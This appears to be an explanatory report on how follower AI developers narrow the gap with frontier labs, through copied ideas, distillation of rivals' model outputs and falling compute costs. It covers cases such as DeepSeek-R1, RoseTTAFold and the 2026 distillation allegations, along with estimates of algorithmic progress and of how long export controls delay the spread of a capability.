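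But recruits also move towards the leaders. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. About 70% of people with new doctorates in AI go straight into industry, according to research cited in *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025). Recruits may also achieve less without their old teams. Schneier on Security's *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* argues that research depends more on teams than on lone geniuses.

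Stealing weights is the only way a follower can get a finished model without a training run, but the thief could still fall behind when the leader releases a successor. There is little public evidence of such theft. OpenAI and an adviser to President Trump suggested in January 2025 that DeepSeek had copied OpenAI's technology, but neither disclosed specific evidence of intellectual property theft, according to AP News' *Did DeepSeek copy ChatGPT to make new AI chatbot?* (2025). They mainly alleged distillation, or training on another model's outputs.

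### Why it helps to know that something works

When a leader succeeds, followers learn that a line of research is not a dead end. Suppose a developer can think of five ways to build a new capability. Each costs $20 million to test, success would be worth $150 million, and the developer thinks there is a 30% chance that one of the five works. Testing them in turn until one succeeds would cost $88 million on average, and the expected return is $45 million, so the developer does not start.

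Then a rival succeeds, and the developer becomes sure that one of the five approaches works. The search now costs $60 million on average and is certain to succeed, so it would be worth starting even if coming second halved the prize to $75 million. If a former employee of the rival also reveals which approach worked, the cost falls to $20 million.

Epoch AI calls the first of these benefits a "four minute mile" effect, because several athletes ran a mile in under four minutes soon after Roger Bannister showed it was possible. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, similarly wrote in a post quoted by the newsletter International Intrigue that copying something known to work is relatively easy.

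### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024. The company said it had used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to train the model to reason in steps before answering. It did not publish the method, and it hid the model's full reasoning from users.

Several developers released reasoning models within months of OpenAI announcing o1. *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek had a smaller preview version of its own in November 2024. DeepSeek released the full model, DeepSeek-R1, in January 2025. Epoch AI has also heard an unconfirmed claim that Anthropic reproduced the technique about two weeks after OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so the true lags were longer than the gaps between release dates.

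DeepSeek described its method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The company started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model it had already trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. It gave the model problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. The model wrote 16 answers to each problem, and training made the better ones more likely. The weight on each answer was

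A = (r − mean)/standard deviation,

where *r* is the answer's reward and the mean and standard deviation cover all 16. If four answers earn a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, each correct answer has a weight of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. In an early version, called R1-Zero, this training raised accuracy on a mathematics competition for school students from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek then added further stages of training because R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed languages.

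The main reinforcement learning runs used 512 Nvidia H800 chips for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero and another 80 hours to train R1. If the chips ran at 30% of their peak speed, that is about 1.5 × 10²³ calculations. Epoch AI estimates 4 × 10²⁴ for R1 as a whole, so these runs were about 4% of the total. Most of the computing had gone into the base model, and a follower without one would have had to train one first.

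Epoch AI's figure for o1 is 4 × 10²⁵, ten times its figure for R1, but it calls the o1 figure a speculative guess. OpenAI had also announced o1's successor, o3, a month before R1 came out, so DeepSeek had caught up with a model that was no longer OpenAI's best.

Spillovers cannot explain all of DeepSeek's speed. Its researchers had published the training method, GRPO, in 2024, before anyone outside OpenAI could use o1. They may have needed o1 mainly as evidence that the approach was worth scaling up. DeepSeek could also have learned from OpenAI's outputs, since it acknowledges that the web pages in its training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. It denies deliberately including such answers in the last phase of the base model's training. Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face told Scientific American that other laboratories' replications suggest the method works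 well enough without such answers.

### Rebuilding AlphaFold 2

Academics faced a similar problem after Google DeepMind presented AlphaFold 2 at a conference in late 2020. AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks, was far more accurate than any rival. DeepMind outlined the design in a talk but did not publish the full method until 15 July 2021.

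A team led from the University of Washington published its own system, RoseTTAFold, on the same day, after posting a preprint in June. *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a three-track neural network* (Baek, DiMaio and colleagues, 2021) lists five things the team knew from the talk, including that AlphaFold 2 worked from collections of related protein sequences and that DeepMind had trained the whole network together, from input sequences to final coordinates. The team did not know the detailed architecture or training procedure, so it tried many ways of passing information between parts of the network. Its best version processed the sequence, the distances between building blocks and the three-dimensional coordinates side by side.

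RoseTTAFold came close to AlphaFold 2 but did not match it. From a chart in the RoseTTAFold paper, Epoch AI read average scores of 80.3% for RoseTTAFold and 90.2% for AlphaFold 2, where 100% is a perfect match. Baek and colleagues thought limited hardware might explain part of the difference. Their chips did not have enough memory to train on large proteins whole, so they used fragments.

The available estimates do not settle whether RoseTTAFold took less computation to train than AlphaFold 2. Epoch AI estimates about 1.4 × 10²¹ calculations for RoseTTAFold, based on four weeks on 64 Nvidia V100 chips, and 3 × 10²¹ for AlphaFold 2. But the RoseTTAFold estimate appears to leave out the V100's tensor cores, which are circuits designed for AI calculations. Including them under the same assumptions would raise it to about 5.8 × 10²¹, nearly twice AlphaFold 2's total.

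A later project, OpenFold, could work from the published method, although DeepMind had not released its training code. *OpenProteinSet* reports that OpenFold, trained on 44 Nvidia A100 chips, scored 73.8 on 90 test proteins, compared with AlphaFold 2's 74.6, a difference well within the margin of error. The OpenFold researchers could not afford to repeat every step, so they used AlphaFold 2's weights to produce some of the training data. An outline of the idea had been enough to get close to AlphaFold 2's performance, but near-parity came only after DeepMind published the details and the weights.

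In both cases the imitators were already strong. Baek's colleagues had finished second to DeepMind at the 2020 conference, and DeepSeek had its own base model and training method. Both could measure progress on public problems with known answers. Followers might take much longer to copy a method that depends on private data or whose results are hard to check. Failed attempts rarely lead to a paper, so these two successes cannot show how often followers reproduce a leader's work.

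### Secrecy as a defence

Leading companies have responded by publishing less. Semafor reported in February 2024 that they were asking staff to keep results secret and, in some cases, to stop publishing papers. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found some evidence that companies published less AI research in 2024 than in 2023. The decline was particularly steep at Google DeepMind, possibly because it was holding papers back for competitive reasons.

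Longer records are harder to interpret. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that industry funded 11% of papers at top AI conferences in 2020 and 9% in 2022, and suggests cost-cutting and a move to preprints as possible reasons. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) examined 56,800 papers from five leading conferences and found that the share with an industry author has fallen since its peak between 2018 and 2021. But the conferences published ten times as many papers in 2024 as in 2014, so a smaller share does not necessarily mean fewer industry papers.

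What companies withhold matters more than how many papers they publish. Coakley and colleagues suggest that the code and data companies still release may no longer give them a competitive edge. Stanford HAI (2026) found in its annual AI Index that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, number of parameters, amount of data or training time for several of their largest systems. Other research has become easier to reuse, as the share of papers that offer their code rose from 13% to 69% between 2014 and 2024.

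Secrecy works best for tacit knowledge, the practical skill that researchers gain by trial and error and seldom write down. For example, DeepSeek's team found that one setting in its reinforcement learning could make the model worse if it was too low and could make training unstable if it was too high. DeepSeek published the value it used. A follower that can study only the product must find such values itself, and each attempt uses compute.

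A company that sells its model cannot hide that the model works. Secrecy about methods can also make recruiting harder, since companies for years attracted academics partly by letting them publish, as Semafor notes. With o1 and AlphaFold 2, withholding the method delayed capable followers by months. A delay of that length could still be valuable to a leader that uses the time to develop its next model.

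### Can copied ideas make up for less compute?

Followers often have far less compute than leaders. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai) combined. Epoch AI concluded in April 2026 that copying innovations probably cannot make up for a tenfold gap, but it did not rule out that copying could do so if there were more breakthroughs as large as reasoning models.

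Epoch AI bases part of its case on economic research into other industries. One study found that a firm's market value rises by 2–3% when other companies working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10%. If that relationship held for much larger changes, ten times as much research by others would multiply the firm's value by only 1.6 to 2. Epoch AI acknowledges that market value is not directly comparable with compute, so this is weak evidence about how much compute a copied idea can replace.

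Epoch AI also points out that a follower that understood a new method immediately would still need a training run of perhaps three months, while the leader kept advancing. This delay explains why a follower stays behind, but not why the gap would grow. The delay can also be much shorter if the follower can add the method to a model it already has. DeepSeek's 278 hours of reinforcement learning would take less than 12 days if run back to back, though the experiments before them took longer.

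If copying saved followers most of the work of research, they should need fewer experiments. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which Epoch AI takes as evidence that spillovers are limited. However, Epoch AI's more detailed comparison, which had only three data points, was inconclusive. MiniMax devoted a relatively large share of its research compute to final training, as expected of a company that learns from the frontier, but Zhipu AI did not.

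Leaders can also copy followers, especially followers that publish their methods. Suppose a leader knows 100 useful techniques and a follower knows 80, including 75 that the leader also knows. If they shared everything, both would know 105 and the gap would disappear. If only the follower published, the leader would know 105 and the gap would grow from 20 to 25. DeepSeek publishes its methods while the leading American companies withhold many of theirs, so the exchange may favour the leaders. Leaders may also benefit more from some ideas, such as the transformer design behind modern language models, because these save more compute in larger training runs.

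The short lag between open-weight models and the closed frontier suggests that something offsets much of the shortage of compute. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's data centre capacity grew about threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and its *Leading AI companies* puts growth in Anthropic's spending on compute at fourfold a year. At those rates, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute has about as much as the leader had 20 to 25 months earlier. Yet Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the best open-weight models, many of them from developers with much less compute, have trailed the closed frontier by only about four months since January 2026.

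Copied ideas may account for part of that difference, but followers also make their own discoveries, train on leaders' outputs and can concentrate their compute on fewer models. The four-month lag is consistent with Epoch AI's judgement that followers with a tenth of the compute cannot catch up with the leaders. Spillovers could still explain why some of them are months behind rather than years.

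## Training on a leader's outputs

A follower can learn from a leader's model without knowing how the leader built it. In distillation, a developer trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another, usually stronger model (the teacher). Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. A follower can do much the same with a rival's model if it can query it.

### How distillation works

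A developer without access to the teacher's weights works in four steps:

1. It collects questions or tasks in the fields where it wants its own model to improve.
2. It puts them to the teacher and saves the answers, along with any reasoning the teacher shows.
3. It discards poor answers, for example by checking mathematical results or running the code.
4. It trains the student to predict the saved answers, one token at a time.

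Researchers originally used "distillation" for a stricter method, in which the student learns the probability the teacher gives to every possible next token. After "The capital of Australia is", a teacher might give "Canberra" 95% and "Sydney" 4%, but a student that sees only the finished text learns just "Canberra". The AI researcher Nathan Lambert notes in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that companies selling access to their models do not reveal enough for this method. The leader can use it on its own models, and anyone can use it on an open-weight model.

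A teacher model can also grade the student model's answers, write new practice tasks or clean up existing training data. Lambert thinks most distillation is mundane data processing of this last kind.

### Which abilities transfer

Distillation works well for habits that are visible in an answer, such as breaking a problem into steps, checking a result or calling a tool at the right moment. It can quickly improve a student model whose developer has little training data in a field. Factual knowledge is harder to fit into a small student. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's "mini" models often do worse on tasks that require a lot of recall.

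Skill at long or difficult tasks depends more on reinforcement learning from the student's own attempts. Another model's attempts are a poor substitute, because the student has to learn which of its own habits lead to success. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues that the largest gains come from this kind of training and that distilled data mainly provide a starting point for it.

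Distillation can still save a lot of work by giving the student a better starting point. DeepSeek's method compares 16 answers to each problem, and if all 16 are wrong, the model learns nothing from them. A student that solves a type of problem once in 1,000 attempts gets at least one correct answer in only 1.6% of groups of 16. If distillation raises its success rate to 5%, it gets at least one in 56% of groups.

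Models can also learn to reason without a teacher, as R1-Zero did. DeepSeek repeated the experiment with Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model released in August 2024, before anyone could have trained it on o1's outputs. After reinforcement learning, it scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary version.

Distillation may be losing importance as developers do more reinforcement learning. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert describes it as the start of a long process and expects its share of the final performance to keep falling. Most reinforcement learning compute goes into generating the model's own attempts, so a follower has to supply that compute itself.

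### DeepSeek's distilled models

The best public measurements come from DeepSeek, which used R1 as a teacher for smaller open-weight models. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the company trained them on 800,000 examples, most of them generated with R1, and used no reinforcement learning afterwards. The table shows the students based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models and two models for comparison. MATH is a set of competition problems, and GPQA a set of graduate-level science questions.

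| Model | Parameters | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 671 billion, of which 37 billion are active at a time | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen2.5 | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen2.5 | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen2.5 | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |
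| Qwen2.5 with reinforcement learning only | 32 billion | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 version | not public | 9.3% | 74.6% | 49.9% |

The largest student scored within about seven points of R1 on AIME. It also scored nearly 26 points higher than a model of the same size that DeepSeek had trained by trial and error alone for more than 10,000 steps. At this size, copying a strong teacher worked better and took less compute.

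Epoch AI estimates that the data came to about 4 billion tokens, or 0.03% of what DeepSeek used to train R1's base model. But the method was cheap only because the teacher and the student's base model, both expensive to train, already existed.

DeepSeek's paper describes ordinary training on text generated by the teacher model, although Epoch AI's article says that DeepSeek used the teacher's probabilities. If the paper is right, an outsider could have done the same with R1, which shows its reasoning. It would be harder with a model like o1, whose developer hides the full reasoning.

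### Why one benchmark overstates the gain

How much compute distillation appears to save depends heavily on the test. Epoch AI estimates that it reduced the initial training compute the Qwen2.5 models needed by a factor of hundreds or more for a given MATH score, but by only several times for a given GPQA score.

MATH makes the students look closer to R1 than they are, partly because its questions are too easy to show the difference. The 7-billion-parameter student has 95% of R1's MATH score but only 70% of its AIME score. On GPQA, where random guessing would earn 25%, it scores about half as far above that level as R1 does. Developers can also choose training questions that resemble a particular test, which raises the score more than general ability.

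A fairer estimate needs a model that does well across many subjects. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a 32-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI that came close to Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B after training on about a sixth as many tokens. Because the two models are the same size, it used roughly a sixth of the training compute. An improved version, Olmo 3.1, scored slightly higher than Qwen 3 on MATH (96.2% against 95.4%) but clearly lower on GPQA (57.5% against 67.3%).

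Epoch AI treats the sixfold saving as an upper bound on what distillation contributed, because the Olmo team also improved its data selection and training methods. The token count also does not include the computing used to produce the teachers' answers. Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, says the project used millions of chip-hours to generate synthetic data. The main training took 56 days on up to 1,024 chips, or at most 1.4 million chip-hours. The chips were not all of the same type, but the omitted computing was clearly substantial. When a follower queries a rival's model, the rival's chips do this work and the follower pays only the fee.

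Epoch AI thinks GPT-5-mini may have several times fewer parameters than GPT-5, yet human judges preferred GPT-5 only about 56% of the time. However, OpenAI could use GPT-5's output probabilities to train the smaller model, which an outside follower could not do.

Epoch AI guessed from this evidence in April 2026 that distillation lets a follower approach the frontier's broad abilities with several times less compute, but not ten times less. It calls the evidence patchy, and the comparisons measure tokens or parameters rather than compute directly.

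Even a saving of that size could shorten a follower's lag considerably. At recent growth rates, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute is 20 to 25 months behind. If capability depended only on compute and methods, and the leader gained nothing from distillation itself, a fourfold saving would cut that lag to 8 to 10 months, and a sixfold saving to about 4 to 6. Distillation could therefore explain much of why the best open-weight models lag by four months rather than 20 to 25. Its contribution is probably smaller than these figures suggest, because leaders also train on synthetic data from their own models.

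### The allegations of 2026

American developers say that Chinese companies have distilled their models on a large scale without permission. OpenAI repeated its accusation against DeepSeek in a letter to a US House committee on 12 February 2026. According to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, OpenAI described "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the work of American companies and claimed that Chinese developers had moved from copying reasoning to combining synthetic data with further stages of training.

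Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three companies of violating its terms of service and gave figures:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Abilities it allegedly sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, marking answers, and avoiding politically sensitive content |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, use of tools and computers, and vision |
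| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding and use of tools over many steps |

Anthropic said it had high confidence in each attribution, but it published only a summary of its evidence. It also argued that these companies' rapid progress depended "in significant part" on American models and therefore did not prove that export controls had failed. As a competitor, Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion.

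None of the three labs had replied publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Anthropic made a similar accusation against Alibaba in June. Chen and Zhang (2026) received no comment from Alibaba for *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, their article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

In September, several US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models. China's commerce ministry called the charges groundless and distillation a normal practice, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry did not deny that Chinese companies distil American models, and said that American companies distil Chinese ones. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*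 (2026) cites a claim that the American company Thinking Machines did this, using Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data.

### How much difference it made

Lambert considered DeepSeek's alleged 150,000 exchanges too few to matter. For Moonshot and MiniMax together, he estimated 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. That is 8 to 20 times the 20 billion tokens of example answers in Olmo 3's training, and he thought this much data could meaningfully improve the companies' models. But he did not think it was a crucial factor in their abilities or that anyone could easily measure its effect on the lag.

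The volume of outputs alone is a poor guide to how much a model gains from training on them. On Lambert's assumptions, DeepSeek's exchanges would contain 1.5 to 3.8 billion tokens, nearly as many as it used to distil R1 into much smaller models. The effect was probably far weaker this time, because DeepSeek's own model was already strong and it used some of the exchanges only to mark answers or reword questions. Researchers have also found that training on some teachers' outputs unexpectedly makes a student worse, and that the strongest model is often not the best teacher.

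In July, a White House official accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3. China's foreign ministry answered that the country's AI progress came from "self-reliance" (Gokce, 2026, *China says AI progress driven by 'self-reliance'*). Lambert thought Fable had probably come out too late to influence Kimi K3, though it could help later models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) mentions one distillation case that involved its Fable or Mythos-class models.

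The Zyphra researcher goes further than Lambert and argues that Chinese developers would not slow down much if they lost access to American models. The researcher says they distil mainly because it is cheaper, and could instead pay Chinese experts to write worked solutions, as American companies already pay experts. Both writers use distillation to build models, so they have some interest in defending it.

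Companies probably differ in how much they depend on a leader's outputs. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that independent developers are short of good data, while those inside large technology companies can use data from other parts of the business. The later accusation against Alibaba suggests that large companies may distil too, but does not show that they need to. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* notes that none of the disclosures measure how much distillation has contributed to Chinese AI as a whole. A direct test would compare two otherwise identical models, one trained with the leader's outputs and one without, but no accused company has published one.

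### Catching up without overtaking

Distillation helps a follower most when it is far behind. As the follower catches up, fewer of the leader's answers are better than its own, and it has no answers to copy for problems the leader cannot solve. DeepSeek concluded from its experiments that further progress may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. Both need compute, and the leader usually has more of it.

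A student model can occasionally outperform the model it learns from. Lambert recalls that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was for a time better than the larger Claude Opus, and attributes much of this to good distillation from versions of Opus. A follower could also combine the strengths of several teachers, or use the compute it saves for its own research. In each case, though, the student needs something beyond one leader's answers to get ahead.

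The method also works only on models that outsiders can query, so a leader can block it by keeping a model private. Copying can start almost immediately after a model becomes available. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Followers that lose access to the newest models can still train on the outputs of older ones and of open-weight models, including one another's, but these models are behind the frontier.

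## The falling cost of a given capability

Even a follower that cannot query the leader's models can eventually match what those models do now, because any given capability becomes cheaper to build. Training a program to label photographs with 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021 (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023, *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*).

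Costs fall because chips perform more calculations per dollar and better algorithms need fewer calculations. Between 2006 and 2021, AI chips' performance per dollar doubled about every two years. Algorithms for image recognition improved faster, halving the compute needed for 93% accuracy every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Over four years, these rates imply a fourfold gain from chips and a 40-fold gain from algorithms. Together, these gains would cut costs about 160-fold, which is close to the actual 200-fold fall.

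### Access and performance

Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of this trend. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys higher performance each year, which helps the leader too.

Suppose a new capability would cost $1 billion to train, and the cost falls tenfold every two years. Three developers have fixed budgets of $500 million, $50 million and $5 million.

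| Year | Cost of the capability | Who can afford it | Leader's budget as a multiple of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | Nobody | 0.5 |
| 2 | $100 million | The leader | 5 |
| 4 | $10 million | The leader and the second developer | 50 |
| 6 | $1 million | All three | 500 |

By year 6, even the smallest developer has the capability. But the leader can by then train a model that takes 500 times as much computing, and still reaches each new level two years before the second developer. So cheaper capability does not close the gap by itself. If both sides benefit equally from better chips and methods, a tenfold difference in compute remains tenfold.

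The gap between leader and follower can close if performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a larger budget now adds almost no accuracy. Diminishing returns have a similar but weaker effect, and MIT IDE (2026), a policy brief from MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, relies on them to argue that cheap models will approach the best ones. If ten times as much compute always cuts prediction error by 11%, a leader with ten times the follower's compute is ahead by 0.33 when the follower's error is 3.0 and by 0.22 when it is 2.0. But in a contest such as financial trading, a competitor with even a tiny advantage can win most of the reward.

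The gap can also widen because leaders raise their budgets. OpenAI spent about $4.6 million on training GPT-3 in 2020 and reportedly up to $100 million on GPT-4 by 2023. Leaders may also gain more efficiency than their followers by keeping their best methods secret or designing their own chips, as Google and Amazon do.

### How fast algorithms improve

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less training compute a given capability needs each year. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) analysed more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed halved about every eight months, or fell nearly threefold each year. The 95% confidence interval is 5 to 14 months, which means a yearly fall of between 5.3-fold and 1.8-fold. The estimate covers only initial training, so it leaves out techniques applied afterwards,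 such as reinforcement learning for reasoning.

A newer estimate from Epoch AI is about sixfold a year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put models on a common scale using 38 benchmarks, and described a model's capability *C* as

C = k × ln(F) + b,

where *F* is its training compute, *k* is the benefit of extra compute and *b* is the quality of its methods and data. To find *k*, they compared models within three generations of Meta's Llama series, because models of the same generation share methods but differ in compute. The average *k* was 0.168, and *b* rose by 0.297 a year among frontier models. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

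This result depends heavily on *k*, which is estimated from only 12 models. Estimating it from Llama 2 alone gives a fourfold yearly fall, while Llama 3.1 alone gives a 20-fold fall. Allowing for statistical error widens the range to anywhere from no improvement to 50-fold.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a much higher estimate in December 2025, but for a different quantity. Its paper, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, measures how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls. Followers can match a model with less compute partly by distilling it, or because they know its level is achievable. Neither helps a leader go beyond its own best model, so catch-up can be faster than progress at the frontier.

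A MIRI researcher tracked the least compute used to reach each of a series of scores on an index of ten benchmarks between 2023 and 2025. The compute needed for a given score fell by a median of 16-fold a year and a weighted average of nearly 60-fold. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed Qwen2.5-72B with roughly a tenth of the training compute, about seven and a half months after the older model's release. At that rate, the compute needed would fall about 40-fold in a year.

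A critic who discussed *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* with its author thought the method unreliable because the rates for individual scores ranged from twofold to about 30,000-fold a year. Removing two models that the critic suspected of wasting compute lowered the weighted average to 44-fold but left the median at 16-fold. The critic also noted that developers increasingly tune their models to benchmarks and that reasoning models use more compute when they answer. Even so, the critic and the author both thought threefold a year was too low for catch-up progress. The author's overall estimate was 20-fold, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and 200-fold.

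### Why the estimates disagree

Few developers disclose how much compute they use, and most benchmarks become too easy before researchers can use them to track progress for long. Some statistical models also assume that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites an argument that, because of this assumption, the true rate could be up to nine times slower than the 2024 estimate. Its author, who also led the 2024 and 2025 studies, guesses that the rate is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50.

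Better data may account for much of the progress that researchers attribute to algorithms. Developers now filter their training data carefully and generate some of it with other models. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* held data and model size fixed and found progress of only about 1.6-fold a year. A follower that knows a leader's algorithms may therefore still lack the most valuable part of the leader's method, the data.

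Some improvements also help large developers more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the gains (on a logarithmic scale) at 2023 compute levels to the switch from the LSTM, an older network design, to the transformer. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and the amount of data. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ calculations to 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. At 10¹⁶ calculations, a decade of better algorithms may have brought a smaller gain (20-fold) than a decade of better chips (32-fold).

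If future breakthroughs have the same property, a follower with little compute will benefit less from them even if the leader publishes everything. But the evidence comes from small experiments. The researchers trained models with up to 10¹⁸ calculations and extrapolated to 10²³, a hundred thousand times as many.

### Price per token and price per task

Customers care about the cost of using a model rather than the cost of training it. According to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), GPT-3 cost $60 per million tokens in June 2020, while Google's far more capable Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.10 in February 2025. That is a 600-fold fall, or about fourfold a year.

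The price per token for a fixed level of capability has fallen faster. Epoch AI found that it fell 9-fold, 40-fold and 900-fold per year at three different levels, and MIRI calculated a weighted average of about 82-fold.

But newer models often write many more tokens to complete the same task. If an old model costs $10 per million tokens and writes 2,000, the task costs two cents. If a newer model costs $1 per million tokens but writes 10,000, the task costs one cent, so a tenfold cut in the price per token only halves the price of the task. This is why the newer model in the Qwen example was more expensive to use.

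*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) accounts for the number of tokens used and finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. Some of this fall came from cheaper chips and from competition, which reduces profit margins. Among open-weight models, with the effect of better chips removed, the price fell about threefold a year. The fastest falls in token prices therefore greatly overstate how quickly AI work becomes cheaper.

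### From a compute gap to a lag

We can use these rates to estimate how far a follower would lag because it has less compute. Suppose the leader always has *R* times as much compute as the follower, and both know the same methods. Let the leader's compute grow by a factor of *c* each year, and let better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of *e* each year.

The leader's effective compute, which counts better methods as if they were extra chips, grows by a factor of *c* × *e* a year. The follower's effective compute today equals the leader's *t* years ago, when (*c* × *e*)^*t* = *R*. The lag in years is therefore

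t = ln(R)/ln(c × e).

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts growth in training compute for the largest models at about fivefold a year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute grows threefold. The table shows the lag for a tenfold compute gap at both rates:

| Efficiency gain a year | Source | Lag if compute grows threefold a year | Lag if compute grows fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
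| 1.6-fold | Gundlach, fixed data and size | 18 months | 13 months |
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 13 months | 10 months |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 10 months | 8 months |
| 16-fold | MIRI, median | 7 months | 6 months |
| 60-fold | MIRI, weighted average | 5 months | 5 months |

The earlier figure of 20 to 25 months for a tenfold gap was based only on the amount of compute. But the follower can use today's methods, so its models are better than the leader's were when the leader had the same amount of compute.

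Because the lag depends on the logarithm of the compute gap, a hundredfold gap produces only twice the lag of a tenfold gap. The lag grows steadily if the gap keeps widening. If the leader's compute grew fivefold a year, the follower's compute threefold, and efficiency threefold for both, the lag would increase by about 2.3 months every year. Slower growth for everyone would also lengthen the lag, because the leader would have taken longer to make the same progress.

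### Why followers are closer than the formula implies

The formula gives a lag of 8 to 13 months for efficiency gains of three- to sixfold, but the best open-weight models have recently trailed by about four months. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would have to perform as if it had three to five times its actual compute to stay that close.

Distillation could provide most or all of that if Epoch AI's guess of a several-fold saving is right. MIRI's catch-up rates already include distillation, which helps explain why they give shorter lags. Spillovers of ideas cannot explain the difference, because the formula already assumes that the follower knows every method. If the follower's methods were six months out of date, the lag would rise from 10 months to almost 13 in the case where efficiency grows threefold and compute fivefold.

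Total compute may also be the wrong comparison, because a follower can concentrate a larger share of its compute on a single model. If the leader had ten times as much total compute but devoted 10% of it to its main training run, while the follower devoted 30%, the leader's run would use only 3.3 times as much compute as the follower's. The lag in the same case would be about five months.

The follower's benchmark scores may also overstate its capability if it has tuned its models to the tests. In Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, open-weight models trail by six to seven months in cyber capabilities, which is closer to the formula's result. Researchers also compare the frontier with whichever follower is best at the time, and that follower may have more compute or better methods than most.

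### How much time a barrier buys

Government controls on the spread of a dangerous capability can become less effective as its cost falls, even if the government never relaxes them. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma 2026) models actors who acquire a capability when it is worth more to them than it costs. As the cost falls, more actors find it worth acquiring, and the authorities have more of them to monitor.

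Export controls and restrictions on cloud computing raise the cost of a capability, but they only delay its spread. Suppose a capability initially costs $1 billion to train, and a criminal group would pay up to $10 million for it. If algorithms improve threefold a year and chips give 30% more performance per dollar each year, the cost falls 3.9-fold a year, and the group can afford the capability after about 3.4 years. A control that doubles the group's costs delays this by six months, and one that raises them tenfold delays it by 20 months. If algorithms instead improve 16-fold a year, the group can afford the capability after about 18 months. Doubling its costs then adds less than three months, and raising them tenfold adds about nine.

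These delays apply only if the group has to train its own model. It would not have to if any developer published the weights of a model with the capability.

Sytsma recommends enforcement methods whose costs grow slowly as the number of actors rises. For example, it may be easier to check customers at a few large cloud companies than to inspect every developer. He also wants governments to use the time to build defences and to control the other things an attacker needs. For a biological weapon, these might include laboratory materials, which could remain scarce after the AI model becomes cheap.

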